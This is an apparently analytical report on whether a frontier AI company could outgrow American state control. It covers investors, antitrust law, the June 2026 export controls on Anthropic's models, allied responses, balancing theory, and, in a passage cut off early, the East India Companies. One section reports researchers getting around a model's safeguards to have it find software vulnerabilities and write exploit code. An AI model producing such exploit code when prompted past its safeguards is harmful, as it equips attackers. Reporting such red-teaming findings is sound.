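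They would probably not use this power, since they profit so much from the labs' success. Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic, and its shares were worth about $161 billion at the listing price. If dominance added $1 trillion to Anthropic's value, Amazon's share of the gain would be $146 billion, before any extra cloud revenue. On financial grounds alone, Amazon should resist Anthropic's dominance only if it expected to lose more than that elsewhere, for instance on its own models and its stake in OpenAI.

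Microsoft is in a similar position. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11 percent of its revenue. According to an analysis covered in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026), around 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from OpenAI.

Still, an owner's actions helped lead a lab to withdraw its models in June 2026. Nolan reports that Amazon's researchers found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5 and told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the flaw on a call with White House officials about something else. They referred him to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day. The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the flaw or withdraw the models, then imposed export controls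 that led the company to pull them. Amazon had a lot to lose, because Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at the time.

Jassy also told Bessent that other labs' models worried him, and the sources familiar with Amazon describe a chance remark that escalated, so this should not be read as an owner deliberately restraining its firm. The episode does show that an owner with inside knowledge can prompt a powerful response from the host government without a single vote. However, this would no longer work if the firm became more powerful than its state.

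An owner that supplies a lab can also lose leverage over it as the lab grows. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft kept a large stake but gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's cloud business, according to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*. About a week later, OpenAI signed a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon, RTÉ reported. A lab that buys from several cloud providers is much less vulnerable to pressure from any one of them.

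### How rivals can answer

That contract was also a way for OpenAI to avoid running short of computing power. By November 2025 its infrastructure commitments exceeded $1 trillion, according to Fortune (2025), and included projects with Oracle and SoftBank. Rivals that sign such contracts early make it harder for a leader to buy up the supply later, but they also take on bills they can pay only if their models keep selling.

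Rivals can also take some of the leader's customers by releasing cheap open-weight models. Corrigan notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek released models that rivalled American ones on performance and beat them on price and accessibility. OpenAI also released open-weight models in August 2025. But the leader can study and use these models too, while keeping its own best work private.

Another option is to go to court. In August 2025 Musk's xAI sued Apple and OpenAI, alleging that their deal to build ChatGPT into the iPhone shut out competing chatbots. The case concerns distribution, one of the four chokepoints Corrigan identifies in the AI market. The others are computing power, data and access to models.

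Appeals to officials can work quickly. A Reuters source cited in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026) said that Amazon CEO Andy Jassy and several other technology leaders had raised security concerns about Anthropic's models that week. Export controls followed within days. That speed would help against a runaway firm, but a leading firm with friends in government could also appeal to them to act against its challengers.

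### What American competition law can reach

American law forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by shutting out competitors, but allows a monopoly that comes from having a better product. A firm that pulled far ahead by automating its own research would therefore have broken no competition law, even if it became the only supplier.

Some of these tactics carry more legal risk than others. Courts can strike down exclusive contracts that close off much of a market, so a leader that bought up most of the world's chips could face a case. They can also block mergers and share purchases that would substantially reduce competition, although the law exempts shares bought purely as an investment, which may help shareholders without voting rights. Judges rarely force a company to deal with its rivals, so refusing them access or keeping a model private is mostly safe from legal challenge. Hiring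 rivals' staff is usually legal, and courts generally exempt lobbying from competition law because the constitution protects the right to petition the government.

Lina Khan opened an inquiry into the cloud companies' stakes in AI labs when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law. The inquiry led to a staff report in January 2025 but no lawsuit. In November 2026, Khan told Axios that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the FTC's current investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI is about consumer protection.

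Cases that do reach court take years. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, won in August 2024 and got a ruling on remedies in September 2025. That ruling also covered AI, barring Google from exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app as well as its search engine. The FTC sued Meta in December 2020 and lost in November 2025, partly because the market had changed so much in the meantime. A lab doing research at ten times its earlier pace would make nearly 38 years' worth of progress in the time the Justice Department took to win its case against Google.

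Merger review is quicker, because companies must report large deals and wait, usually for 30 days, before completing them. Judges can also issue temporary orders while a case continues. These powers work best against a specific purchase or contract and do little about a lead that a firm has built inside its own data centres.

Corrigan therefore urges the government to act before the market becomes hard to change, and to use public purchasing, research funding and infrastructure as well as lawsuits. One of his main goals is more competition among suppliers of computing power. This would directly help challengers, because a leader would find it harder to buy up capacity from ten suppliers than from three.

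A competition case can still have a large effect if it is resolved in time. The government sued AT&T in 1949 and settled in 1956, on terms that made the company license its more than 7,800 existing patents without royalties. Corrigan cites research that found a 15 percent rise in follow-on innovation outside telecommunications. A court could in principle order an AI firm to license its models to competitors. But the transistor was still worth copying in 1956, nine years after its invention, whereas an AI model can be out of date within months. The order would have to cover each new model, and it would fail if the firm were powerful enough to defy it.

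## Do foreign governments treat an AI firm's power as its home country's power?

If an American AI company's actions frightened other governments, they would have to decide whether to confront the company or the United States. They might see the company as an arm of the United States and direct protests, sanctions or even military threats at Washington. Or they might see it as a separate power and deal with it directly, by bargaining with its executives, regulating its sales or inviting it to relocate.

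These views predict different behaviour when a firm and its host state are in dispute. A government that sees them as a single actor will distrust the firm's products whenever it distrusts the host, and will pay little attention to the dispute. A government that sees them as separate may side with one against the other. Confusing the two becomes dangerous if the firm is outgrowing its host state, because complaints to Washington will achieve nothing once Washington can't make the firm obey.

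In June 2026 the US government cut its allies off from models that Anthropic wanted to sell them, and the allies then had to choose whom to approach.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to trusted partners for defence against hacking. The government had helped test Fable and approved its release, according to a person close to the company cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

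Three days later, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this applied even to its own foreign employees. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a few early testers, such as Cisco, kept a preview version of Mythos.

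The government acted on the flaw that Amazon's researchers had found and the company's chief executive had mentioned to officials. The researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including China's freely available Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. If Anthropic's tests were right, the flaw gave those services little they could not already get, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion.

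Lutnick cited two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets his department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. If a company's products might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, the department's regulations also let it tell the company privately that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds no precedent for using these powers against every foreigner.

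It is also doubtful that letting somebody use a model counts as exporting it. The user gets answers to prompts but never receives the model's weights or source code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls. The government could reply that foreigners can distil a model from its answers, so access gives the technology away. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this reply is weak. The regulations on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though experts can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

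Anthropic therefore had a plausible legal case, but it complied at once and objected in public. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued the government instead, on 23 June. Anthropic had strong reasons to obey, because Lutnick had threatened criminal and civil penalties and the company was preparing to list its shares. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the company had previously resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic could therefore refuse a request from Washington but not an order, even one on doubtful legal grounds, which is good evidence that it had not grown beyond its host state's control.

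On 26 June Lutnick let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. It had also agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on future models. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

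### Where the allies took their complaints

Most of these governments appealed to Washington. Britain spent the first weekend lobbying the White House for an exemption. TNW's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. The remark was anonymous and not a formal reply, but DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026) also reports that the United States rejected the request.

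The European Union had more reason to turn to the company. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but the order blocked that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Yet Brussels opened talks with the White House to get the access back, according to TNW's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

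At the G7 summit in France that week, delegates discussed an exemption for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. They raised it mainly with Lutnick, according to a diplomat cited in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The French president, Emmanuel Macron, promoted the idea among the leaders and also discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports.

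None of this lobbying appears to have worked. Washington lifted the controls for everyone after Anthropic had satisfied the Commerce Department, and it made the allies no promise about future controls. The EU's senior digital official, Roberto Viola, went to Washington to sign up to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on technology supply chains. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, reports that Viola's main request was guaranteed access to American chips and models, and that he came home without even an informal assurance.

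The allies mostly blamed the US government or their own dependence, rather than Anthropic. Macron warned that France would not buy such companies' models "if overnight, you can just flip the switch". His prime minister announced that the civil service would adopt a tool based on AI from the French developer Mistral. Bergen and Nussbaum report in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies* that Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, concluded that Washington saw Europe as an enemy. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder, saying that "Nobody's done anything wrong in this situation" but that countries would be at fault if they did not diversify, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026).

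The allies could tell the firm from the state, and Austria even proposed that the EU host Anthropic. They went to Washington because the US government controlled access. The distinction was easy to draw in this case because the US government had signed the order and Anthropic had publicly objected to it. If a company itself caused the harm and its government kept quiet or defended it, other countries would have much more trouble working out who was responsible.

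Reiners thinks the fear of a kill switch is overblown. He sees the order as a hasty reaction with the only tool available, and thinks a White House that wanted to coerce its allies has less self-destructive ways to do it. He may be right about the motive, but that is little help to a hospital or bank that lost access to the model.

### Huawei and Starlink

Governments treated the Chinese telecoms company Huawei very differently, inferring what it might do from China's political system rather than waiting for it to act. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. In 2018 Australia barred from its 5G mobile networks any supplier likely to take foreign government orders that conflicted with Australian law, which in practice excluded Huawei. The company's founder insisted he would refuse to spy for Beijing, but such a promise offers little assurance if the state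 can compel the person who makes it.

Britain had looked much more closely at Huawei, through a special centre that inspected the firm's equipment. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious engineering flaws, which British security officials did not attribute to interference by the Chinese state. In January 2020 the government decided to let Huawei supply limited parts of Britain's 5G network. It reversed the decision in July, after American sanctions threatened Huawei's supply of chips and made its future equipment harder to vet. Inspection had let Britain treat Huawei as partly separate from the Chinese state, but Britain stopped doing so amid a conflict between the United States and China.

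China also acted as if Huawei's interests were its own. In December 2018 Canada arrested the company's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at the request of the United States. Days later China detained two Canadians. It released them in September 2021, within hours of Canada releasing Meng.

Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's SpaceX, is a better example of a firm acting partly on its own. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a Ukrainian minister asked Musk on Twitter for Starlink, and Musk announced within hours that the service was on. In September 2022 Ukraine asked him to extend coverage to Crimea so that its naval drones could attack the Russian fleet. Musk refused because he feared the attack would lead to a wider war, so a private citizen made a military decision that a government would normally make.

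Musk was not entirely free of his government, however. He later said that American sanctions barred Starlink from Crimea without official approval, and that he would have obeyed a presidential order to turn it on. In 2023 the Pentagon began paying for Starlink in Ukraine under a contract, which gave it more say over the service. According to press reports in February 2025, American negotiators raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access while pressing it for a minerals deal. Musk denied this.

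Ukraine dealt with Musk and Washington at the same time, much as Macron did in 2026. Russia drew less of a distinction between American companies and their government. One of its diplomats warned at the United Nations in 2022 that commercial satellites helping Ukraine could become targets, and the White House promised to respond to any attack on American infrastructure. Iran's strikes on data centres during its 2026 war with the United States suggest that it was also willing to attack companies in a conflict with a state. An ally that relies on a firm has good reason to learn who makes the firm's decisions, while an enemy under attack may care only which side the firm is helping.

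### When a company's acts count as a state's

Under international law, a state is not usually responsible for a private company's acts. The main rules are in the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as binding custom. Neither registering a company nor owning it makes a state responsible for everything the company does.

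The articles make several exceptions. A state is responsible for the conduct of a company that its law has empowered to exercise government authority, such as a contractor running a prison (Article 5). It is also responsible for conduct that it instructed, directed or controlled (Article 8), or that it later acknowledged and adopted as its own (Article 11). If the Pentagon told an AI lab to attack a foreign power grid, for instance, the United States would be responsible for the attack.

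A government's support for a group does not by itself make the government legally responsible for what the group does. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice found that the United States had trained, armed and financed the Contra rebels. It did not hold the United States responsible for the rebels' own abuses, because the court lacked proof that Washington had effective control of the operations in which they took place. By that standard, defence contracts and cheap electricity alone would not make the United States responsible for an AI lab's actions.

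A host state can still be at fault for failing to stop a company. The same court held in the *Corfu Channel* case in 1949 that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights. But this duty generally requires a state to take the measures reasonably available to it, not to succeed. If a firm had become too strong for its government to restrain, the government could say that it had tried, so the legal case against the host state would weaken as the firm became more dangerous.

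Whether a home state is legally responsible for a firm's acts affects how other countries may respond. A state may take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be illegal, to make another state stop a violation, but only against the state responsible. Under their own laws, foreign governments could still ban the firm from their markets or seize any of its assets within their reach. In space law, the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 partly resolves the question of responsibility by making states responsible for their companies' activities in space. The United States is therefore responsible for Starlink's satellites even when Musk makes the decisions. States have not agreed on a similar rule for AI.

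### The fear of being overrun

A frightened government may act before lawyers settle who is responsible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that if other countries believed the United States was about to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI, they might fear that it would use this advantage to destroy them as independent states, which the paper calls "trampling". Some might then start a war to prevent this, even at the risk of nuclear escalation. Fear alone could lead them to do so, even if such an advantage were technically impossible.

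Patell and Guest give several reasons to include private firms in this analysis. The US government can buy AI from them, as it did in 2025 with awards worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It may also become more entangled with them over time, or adversaries may wrongly believe that it has. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers described its abilities as part of American state power.

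The United States could try to reassure such countries, but Patell and Guest use a simple model to show why this is difficult. Suppose an aggressive United States would gain G by trampling a rival and pay a penalty m for breaking its promise not to. The promise holds only if

m ≥ G.

The gain could be enormous, and a country with that much power might no longer care about its reputation or fear sanctions. Spending money now to show good faith doesn't help either, because an aggressive state would also spend it to avoid being attacked before it was ready.

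The rival's choice depends on how likely it thinks the danger is. If it would lose V by being trampled and c by fighting a preventive war, it does better to fight when the probability p of being trampled satisfies

p × V > c.

If being trampled were ten times as bad as the war, for example, a rival would do better to fight whenever the probability of being trampled was above 10 percent. The United States would only need to bring that probability below 10 percent, not to zero. Patell and Guest are therefore more hopeful about reassurance when rivals are unsure that the advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that Washington would abuse it.

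Their proposals assume that the government decides how the technology is used. Appointing officials known for restraint, or giving Congress more control over military action, would not constrain a company that had stopped obeying the government. It would also be harder for Washington to reassure foreign governments, because it would be promising restraint on behalf of a company it didn't control.

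One of their more speculative ideas might still work. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, on the understanding that the host country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. The chips would be just as vulnerable if the company had taken over the decisions, as long as it still needed them and could not retake them by force.

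### Noticing that a firm has slipped its host's control

Foreign governments would need some way to tell that this had happened, and a refusal alone would not show it. After refusing the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic challenged its blacklisting in court, as a company does when it expects the law to bind both sides. A company that lost in court, ignored the ruling and suffered no consequences would be far more alarming.

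That warning might never come, because a government that expected the company to defy an order could avoid giving it. In the 80,000 Hours story, the abandoned attempt to block Apex AI's merger would have looked like an ordinary policy decision to a foreign embassy. Governments also protect their leading companies by choice, so dropped antitrust cases and friendly regulations would prove little. The host state's ability to run its army, tax offices and power grid without the company's systems would be better evidence, but the state would probably keep that information secret.

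Even close allies can struggle to tell whether an AI firm or its government is behind a decision. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given its new model, Mythos 5.1, to Britain's AI Security Institute for pre-release testing, although comparable American bodies had received it. British officials saw the company as following the Trump administration's lead, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public explanation. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra a week earlier, which suggests there was no general ban. Outsiders could not tell whether the American government had asked for the model to stay in America, or Anthropic had guessed what the government wanted, or the company had its own reasons.

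A foreign government that realised too late that the firm's power was separate from the United States' would have spent its time pressing the wrong party. In Davidson's example, the firm's capital doubles every month, so it would quadruple during two months of fruitless talks in Washington. Sanctions on the United States could make things worse by weakening the one government with police and soldiers near the firm's headquarters. A preventive attack could start a war with a nuclear-armed state that was losing control of the firm.

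The opposite mistake would usually do less harm. If European governments had negotiated only with Anthropic in June, they would have wasted some time, because the company could not restore their access without a licence. Macron's approach of talking to both the company and its home government therefore makes sense, as long as governments also watch how the company responds to orders that hurt its interests. If it did stop obeying its home government, foreign governments would need something it wanted or feared, because a good relationship with its chief executive would only give them someone to contact.

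## Do states usually combine against a rising power?

A large group of foreign governments might frighten a dominant AI firm, though one government alone could do little. Political scientists have long argued over whether states usually combine against a rising power. A state balances when it builds up its strength or makes alliances to counter a more powerful actor. It bandwagons when it sides with that actor in return for protection or a share of the gains. European states repeatedly balanced against rulers such as Louis XIV, Napoleon and Hitler, but outside Europe one power has often come to dominate.

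### Balancing against power or against threat

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz wrote that "international politics abhors unbalanced power", and he put balancing at the centre of his theory. No higher authority protects states from each other, so each must protect itself. A state that becomes much stronger than the rest could attack any of them, whatever it intends now. The others respond by forming alliances and building up their own strength, often by copying the leader's weapons and institutions. Waltz expected this in every era, according to Oxford University Press' *What can history tell us about the future of international relations?* (2019).

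Walt argues in *The origins of alliances* that states balance against threats rather than against power alone. A powerful state is more threatening if it is also nearby, well armed for attack and apparently aggressive. Walt tested this on alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found that states joined forces against a threat more often than they sided with it. On this view, Western Europe and Japan sided with the United States in the Cold War, even though it was stronger than the Soviet Union, because the Soviet army was closer and looked more dangerous.

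If Waltz is right, an AI firm's growth should be enough to alarm governments. Walt's theory implies that a distant company that had always behaved well might alarm nobody until it was too late to stop it. Walt thought waiting was dangerous, and in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (1985) he warned that a state that joins the dominant power has to trust in its "continued benevolence".

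### Why coalitions form late or not at all

Holding back a rising power helps every country it might dominate, including those that contributed nothing. Suppose ten countries would each lose $100 billion if a firm became dominant, and stopping it would cost $200 billion. Together they would save $1 trillion, so stopping it is worth the cost. But no country would spend $200 billion alone to save $100 billion, and each would do best if the other nine paid. Leaving the cost to others is called buck-passing.

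*Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) uses the 1930s as its example of buck-passing, in which states leave others to confront a threat. When Hitler sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead. Some leaders in both countries hoped that Germany and the Soviet Union would wear each other out. In 1914 the great powers had made the opposite mistake, each following its allies into war because it needed them for its own security, a pattern the paper calls chain-ganging.

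"Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks" (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) uses leaders' beliefs about warfare to explain why European states followed their allies into war in 1914 but left one another to confront Germany in the 1930s. Before 1914, leaders thought attackers had the advantage, so an ally left to fight alone might quickly collapse. In the 1930s they thought defenders had it, so waiting looked safe. Both beliefs were wrong. Governments that expect to catch up with an AI leader later have a similar reason to wait. If they instead believe that a lead of a few months will decide the outcome, one reckless member of a coalition could drag the rest into a confrontation.

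States can also misjudge which power threatens them. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, point out that several powers may be trying to dominate at once, so a coalition against one can make it easier for another to succeed. European governments that weakened the leading American lab might simply help a second American lab, or a Chinese one. Building up strength at home is also difficult, because the necessary reforms usually hurt influential groups, which resist them. For this reason, Leicht's budget for an allied lab includes compensation.

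Other states join the stronger side because they expect to gain from it, as Schweller describes in *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994). Italy, for example, declared war on France in June 1940, when German troops were only days from Paris. A rising power can encourage this by offering coalition members separate deals. According to Wikisum's summary of Walt's book, states are also more likely to join the stronger side when they have no available allies or when a war is already under way. Delay therefore makes balancing harder, because the leader grows stronger and the remaining states have fewer potential partners.

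### The historical tests

Waltz developed his theory from European history, so more European examples cannot show that it holds elsewhere. Kaufman and colleagues therefore collected eight studies of older or non-European systems, including the Middle East under Assyria, the Greek city-states facing Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India, China's Warring States and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

The studies examined whether power stayed divided among several states, and whether states tried to stop any state that threatened to dominate. The editors counted an alliance as balancing only if its members were trying to check that state. They classed joining it against a local enemy as bandwagoning. These definitions let them distinguish systems in which no state tried to balance from systems in which states tried but failed.

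In case after case, one power came to dominate. In the book's wider survey of more than forty systems over 7,500 years, balanced and unbalanced outcomes were about equally common. Europe was exceptional because no single power dominated it. China's Warring States looked rather like early modern Europe, with several kingdoms competing for survival, but Qin had conquered all its rivals by 221 BC. As Oxford University Press notes, that system of separate states never returned.

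The survey measures how power was distributed, not how often states stopped a power that tried to dominate, so it gives no odds for a particular coalition. It does show that a balance does not always restore itself. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a post about a review of four books, concludes that the strong versions of the theory are inconsistent with the evidence. A weaker version, that states often try to balance whether or not they succeed, might still hold.

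Kaufman and colleagues argue that empires grew larger and more stable when rulers found better ways to govern, and that such inventions could change a whole system quickly. AI that did the work of tax inspectors, analysts and police could be such an invention. In Europe, new powers from the edges of the state system, notably Russia and the United States, helped restore the balance. The state system now covers the whole world, so no outside state is left to do this.

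### Land powers, sea powers and AI firms

Whether states combine also depends on the kind of power they face. In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) compared alliances in Europe and in the global system of sea powers over the past five centuries. They found that states often formed coalitions against a leading power in Europe, but much less often against the leading sea power. Coalitions against the leading sea power became fewer and smaller as power in the global system became more concentrated. States also allied with the leading sea power more often, and in larger groups, than against it.

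Levy and Thompson explain this by arguing that sea powers want access to markets more than the territory of other great powers. Britain had the strongest navy in the world during the Napoleonic Wars, yet the coalitions fought France, whose armies could march on other states' capitals. There are exceptions, such as the American War of Independence, when France, Spain and the Dutch Republic all fought Britain.

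A frontier AI firm looks more like a sea power than a land power. It makes money by selling to foreigners, is far from most of them and has no claim on their land. If the same pattern holds for AI firms, a larger lead would bring the firm more partners and fewer opponents.

The European Union's behaviour in June 2026 fits this pattern. It joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain alliance, in the same month that Washington cut off access to Anthropic's models, although France had at first opposed joining. Japan and South Korea were already members, and Brookings counted 24 signatories by September. However, Pax Silica also helps its members resist Chinese pressure over minerals and chips, so joining could equally be a way to balance against China.

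The comparison with sea powers may also make a dominant firm look safer than it would be. A navy could blockade a great power but rarely conquer it, whereas advanced AI might disable a country's weapons from any distance. A firm whose robots built more robots would also want land and mines abroad. And sea powers were much less restrained towards weaker peoples, many of whom in Asia and Africa lost their independence to European trading empires. If a firm had outgrown the United States, most countries might be closer to the position of those weaker peoples than to that of a great power.

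### When the rising power is a company

Kaufman and colleagues treat any group that deals independently with states as an international actor, especially if it controls an armed force. They cite the Lebanese militia Hezbollah as hard to classify. A company that no longer obeyed its government could therefore count as a power in its own right, even without soldiers.

A dominant AI firm would be harder to recognise as a threat than a rising state. Governments know how to watch for troops near a border, but a firm may have no army or border. Its most dangerous weapon might be a model that finds software flaws, and outsiders cannot count such weapons as they count warships. A traditional defence treaty would also be of little use, because it commits members to fight if one of them is attacked, and a firm that grows by selling software attacks nobody. The coalition would have to agree on boycotts,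 restrictions on supplies or threats to data centres, which would hurt some members far more than others. A ban on selling chipmaking machines, for instance, would do serious harm to the Netherlands and hardly any to Portugal.

The firm's opponents would also want its products. A country that boycotted the best AI would put its businesses at a disadvantage against those in countries that kept buying it. Each government would therefore prefer others to start the boycott, and the firm could reward governments that didn't join with lower prices or earlier access.

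A host state could help or hinder a coalition against the firm. Since American police and courts are closest to the firm, other governments could easily leave the problem to Washington. If they acted themselves, Washington might see this as an attack on the United States and defend the company. But a host government that feared losing control might welcome their help. Coalitions against a rising state have no such potential partner, because no government has authority over that state.

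China would find it harder to rely on others to confront a dominant American firm. Christensen and Snyder, following Waltz, argue that when there are only two superpowers, neither can leave its rival to a third state, because no third state is strong enough. If China is the only state able to confront the firm and its host government, middle powers have even more reason to wait for China to act.

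### Four strategies for middle powers

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four strategies: specialising, aligning, sharing and hedging. It addresses dependence on the United States and China, so the strategies differ in how much they would restrain a single firm.

A country that specialises tries to become indispensable in one part of the AI supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, which gives the Netherlands bargaining power. Of the four strategies, specialising gives a small country the most direct leverage over a firm. But it requires a large investment and a good guess about what AI developers will need in the 2030s. A country can also lose its speciality to a foreign buyer. Google bought the British lab DeepMind in 2014 for more than $500 million,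 which Chatham House now considers a major strategic loss for Britain.

Aligning means committing to one superpower in return for access to its technology. The United Arab Emirates used its money, energy and location to become the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American project to build AI data centres. Aligning is much faster and cheaper than developing AI alone, and may suit a country that faces a serious military threat. But the superpower may change its priorities. The June order applied to all foreign nationals, so the Emirates got no exemption for its close alignment. Aligning with the United States also adds to the computing power of American firms, including any that might become dominant.

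Countries that pool their resources can afford projects that none could pay for alone, as European countries did with the aircraft maker Airbus. They are also harder to isolate and can bargain as a group, but they tend to compete over who pays and who gets the jobs. In February 2025 the EU announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. When it invited bids for the centres in July 2026, it offered up to €10 billion of public money and hoped to attract at least €20 billion from private investors. Brookings sees this as a shrinking public commitment.

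Washington may also discourage pooling. According to Brookings, a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August 2026 tells countries they cannot combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The likely target was a new Chinese-led organisation with 29 founding members, but the wording could also cover an alliance of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

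A country can hedge by buying from several suppliers and building its own systems only where it most needs independence. Japan uses American chips and cloud services but also invests in Japanese-language models for government work. Hedging makes it easier to switch suppliers, and the country's purchases help the leader's competitors survive. But making the different systems work together takes a lot of expertise, and all the suppliers' governments may become suspicious. Hedging can also hide a weakness that the systems share. Noetra, a Japanese project to build AI for robots, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so the United States could still restrict its computing supply.

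Leicht argues in *AI Grand Strategy & The Rest of the World* (2025) that a middle power's best choice depends partly on what the superpowers want. If they mainly want to sell AI, a middle power with enough income can buy from both. If they restrict access to their best models for military reasons, it has to choose a patron and prove that it can keep secrets. Hedging would also lose much of its value if one firm pulled far ahead.

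### The Vassal's Wager

A middle power that expects one superpower to win could back it and hope for good treatment afterwards. *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* calls this the Vassal's Wager. The stakes are much higher than in an ordinary alliance, because the winner could gain a decisive strategic advantage and would then no longer need its allies.

The case for wagering on the likely winner is that the alternatives look poor. Most middle powers cannot build superintelligence first or force the superpowers to stop. Even those with nuclear weapons would struggle to make a credible threat to use them over a research programme. An alliance at least brings access and protection in the meantime, and the winner may treat an ally better than a bystander.

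But the wager succeeds only if the patron reaches superintelligence first, keeps control of it, avoids a devastating war with its rival and then respects its ally's sovereignty. If each step had a 70 percent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the wager would succeed about 24 percent of the time (0.7⁴). The real chances are unknown, but each added condition makes success less likely.

The final condition is especially hard to secure in advance. As Wikisum explains, members of a balancing alliance stay loyal because each is defending itself. In a bandwagoning alliance, the stronger state has to give up something valuable to show that it will not turn on its partner. A superpower with complete dominance could take back almost anything it gave up. Leicht expects that even if Europeans grew richer under such an arrangement, they would eventually be unable to refuse American demands for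 land, resources or military bases.

Forethought's newsletter argues that the United States may need its allies' help to stay ahead of China, so they should demand terms for that help while the need lasts. This is better than unconditional support, but the allies would lose their bargaining power once the United States was safely ahead. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* rejects this strategy and proposes that middle powers form a treaty coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence. The coalition's members would have to overcome the same temptation to leave the burden to others.

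A dominant firm adds another condition to the wager, because the patron's government must still control the company when the promise has to be kept. With the same illustrative odds, the chance of success would fall to 17 percent.

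## Did the rivalry of the English and Dutch East India Companies restrain either one?

The English and Dutch East India Companies are a good test of whether powerful companies keep each other in check, because both had soldiers and warships, and for most of two centuries each tried to keep the other out of Asia's best markets. The English company received its charter on the last day of 1600, and the Dutch company, often called the VOC after its Dutch initials, received its own in 1602.

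Many historians now call the two firms company-states, a term Philip Stern coined in his work on the English company. *Company-states and the creation of the global international system* (Phillips and Sharman, 2020) describes company-states as hybrids. Merchants and investors owned them and wanted profits, but the companies could also make treaties, collect taxes, try criminals and wage war outside Europe. Rulers gave them these powers because early modern governments had too little money and too few officials to run distant empires themselves.

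Older histories treated the companies either as ordinary businesses or as tools of their governments. Stern and others see them as political actors in their own right. Both views are partly right, and the governments made many of the important decisions in the companies' early quarrels.

### An unequal start

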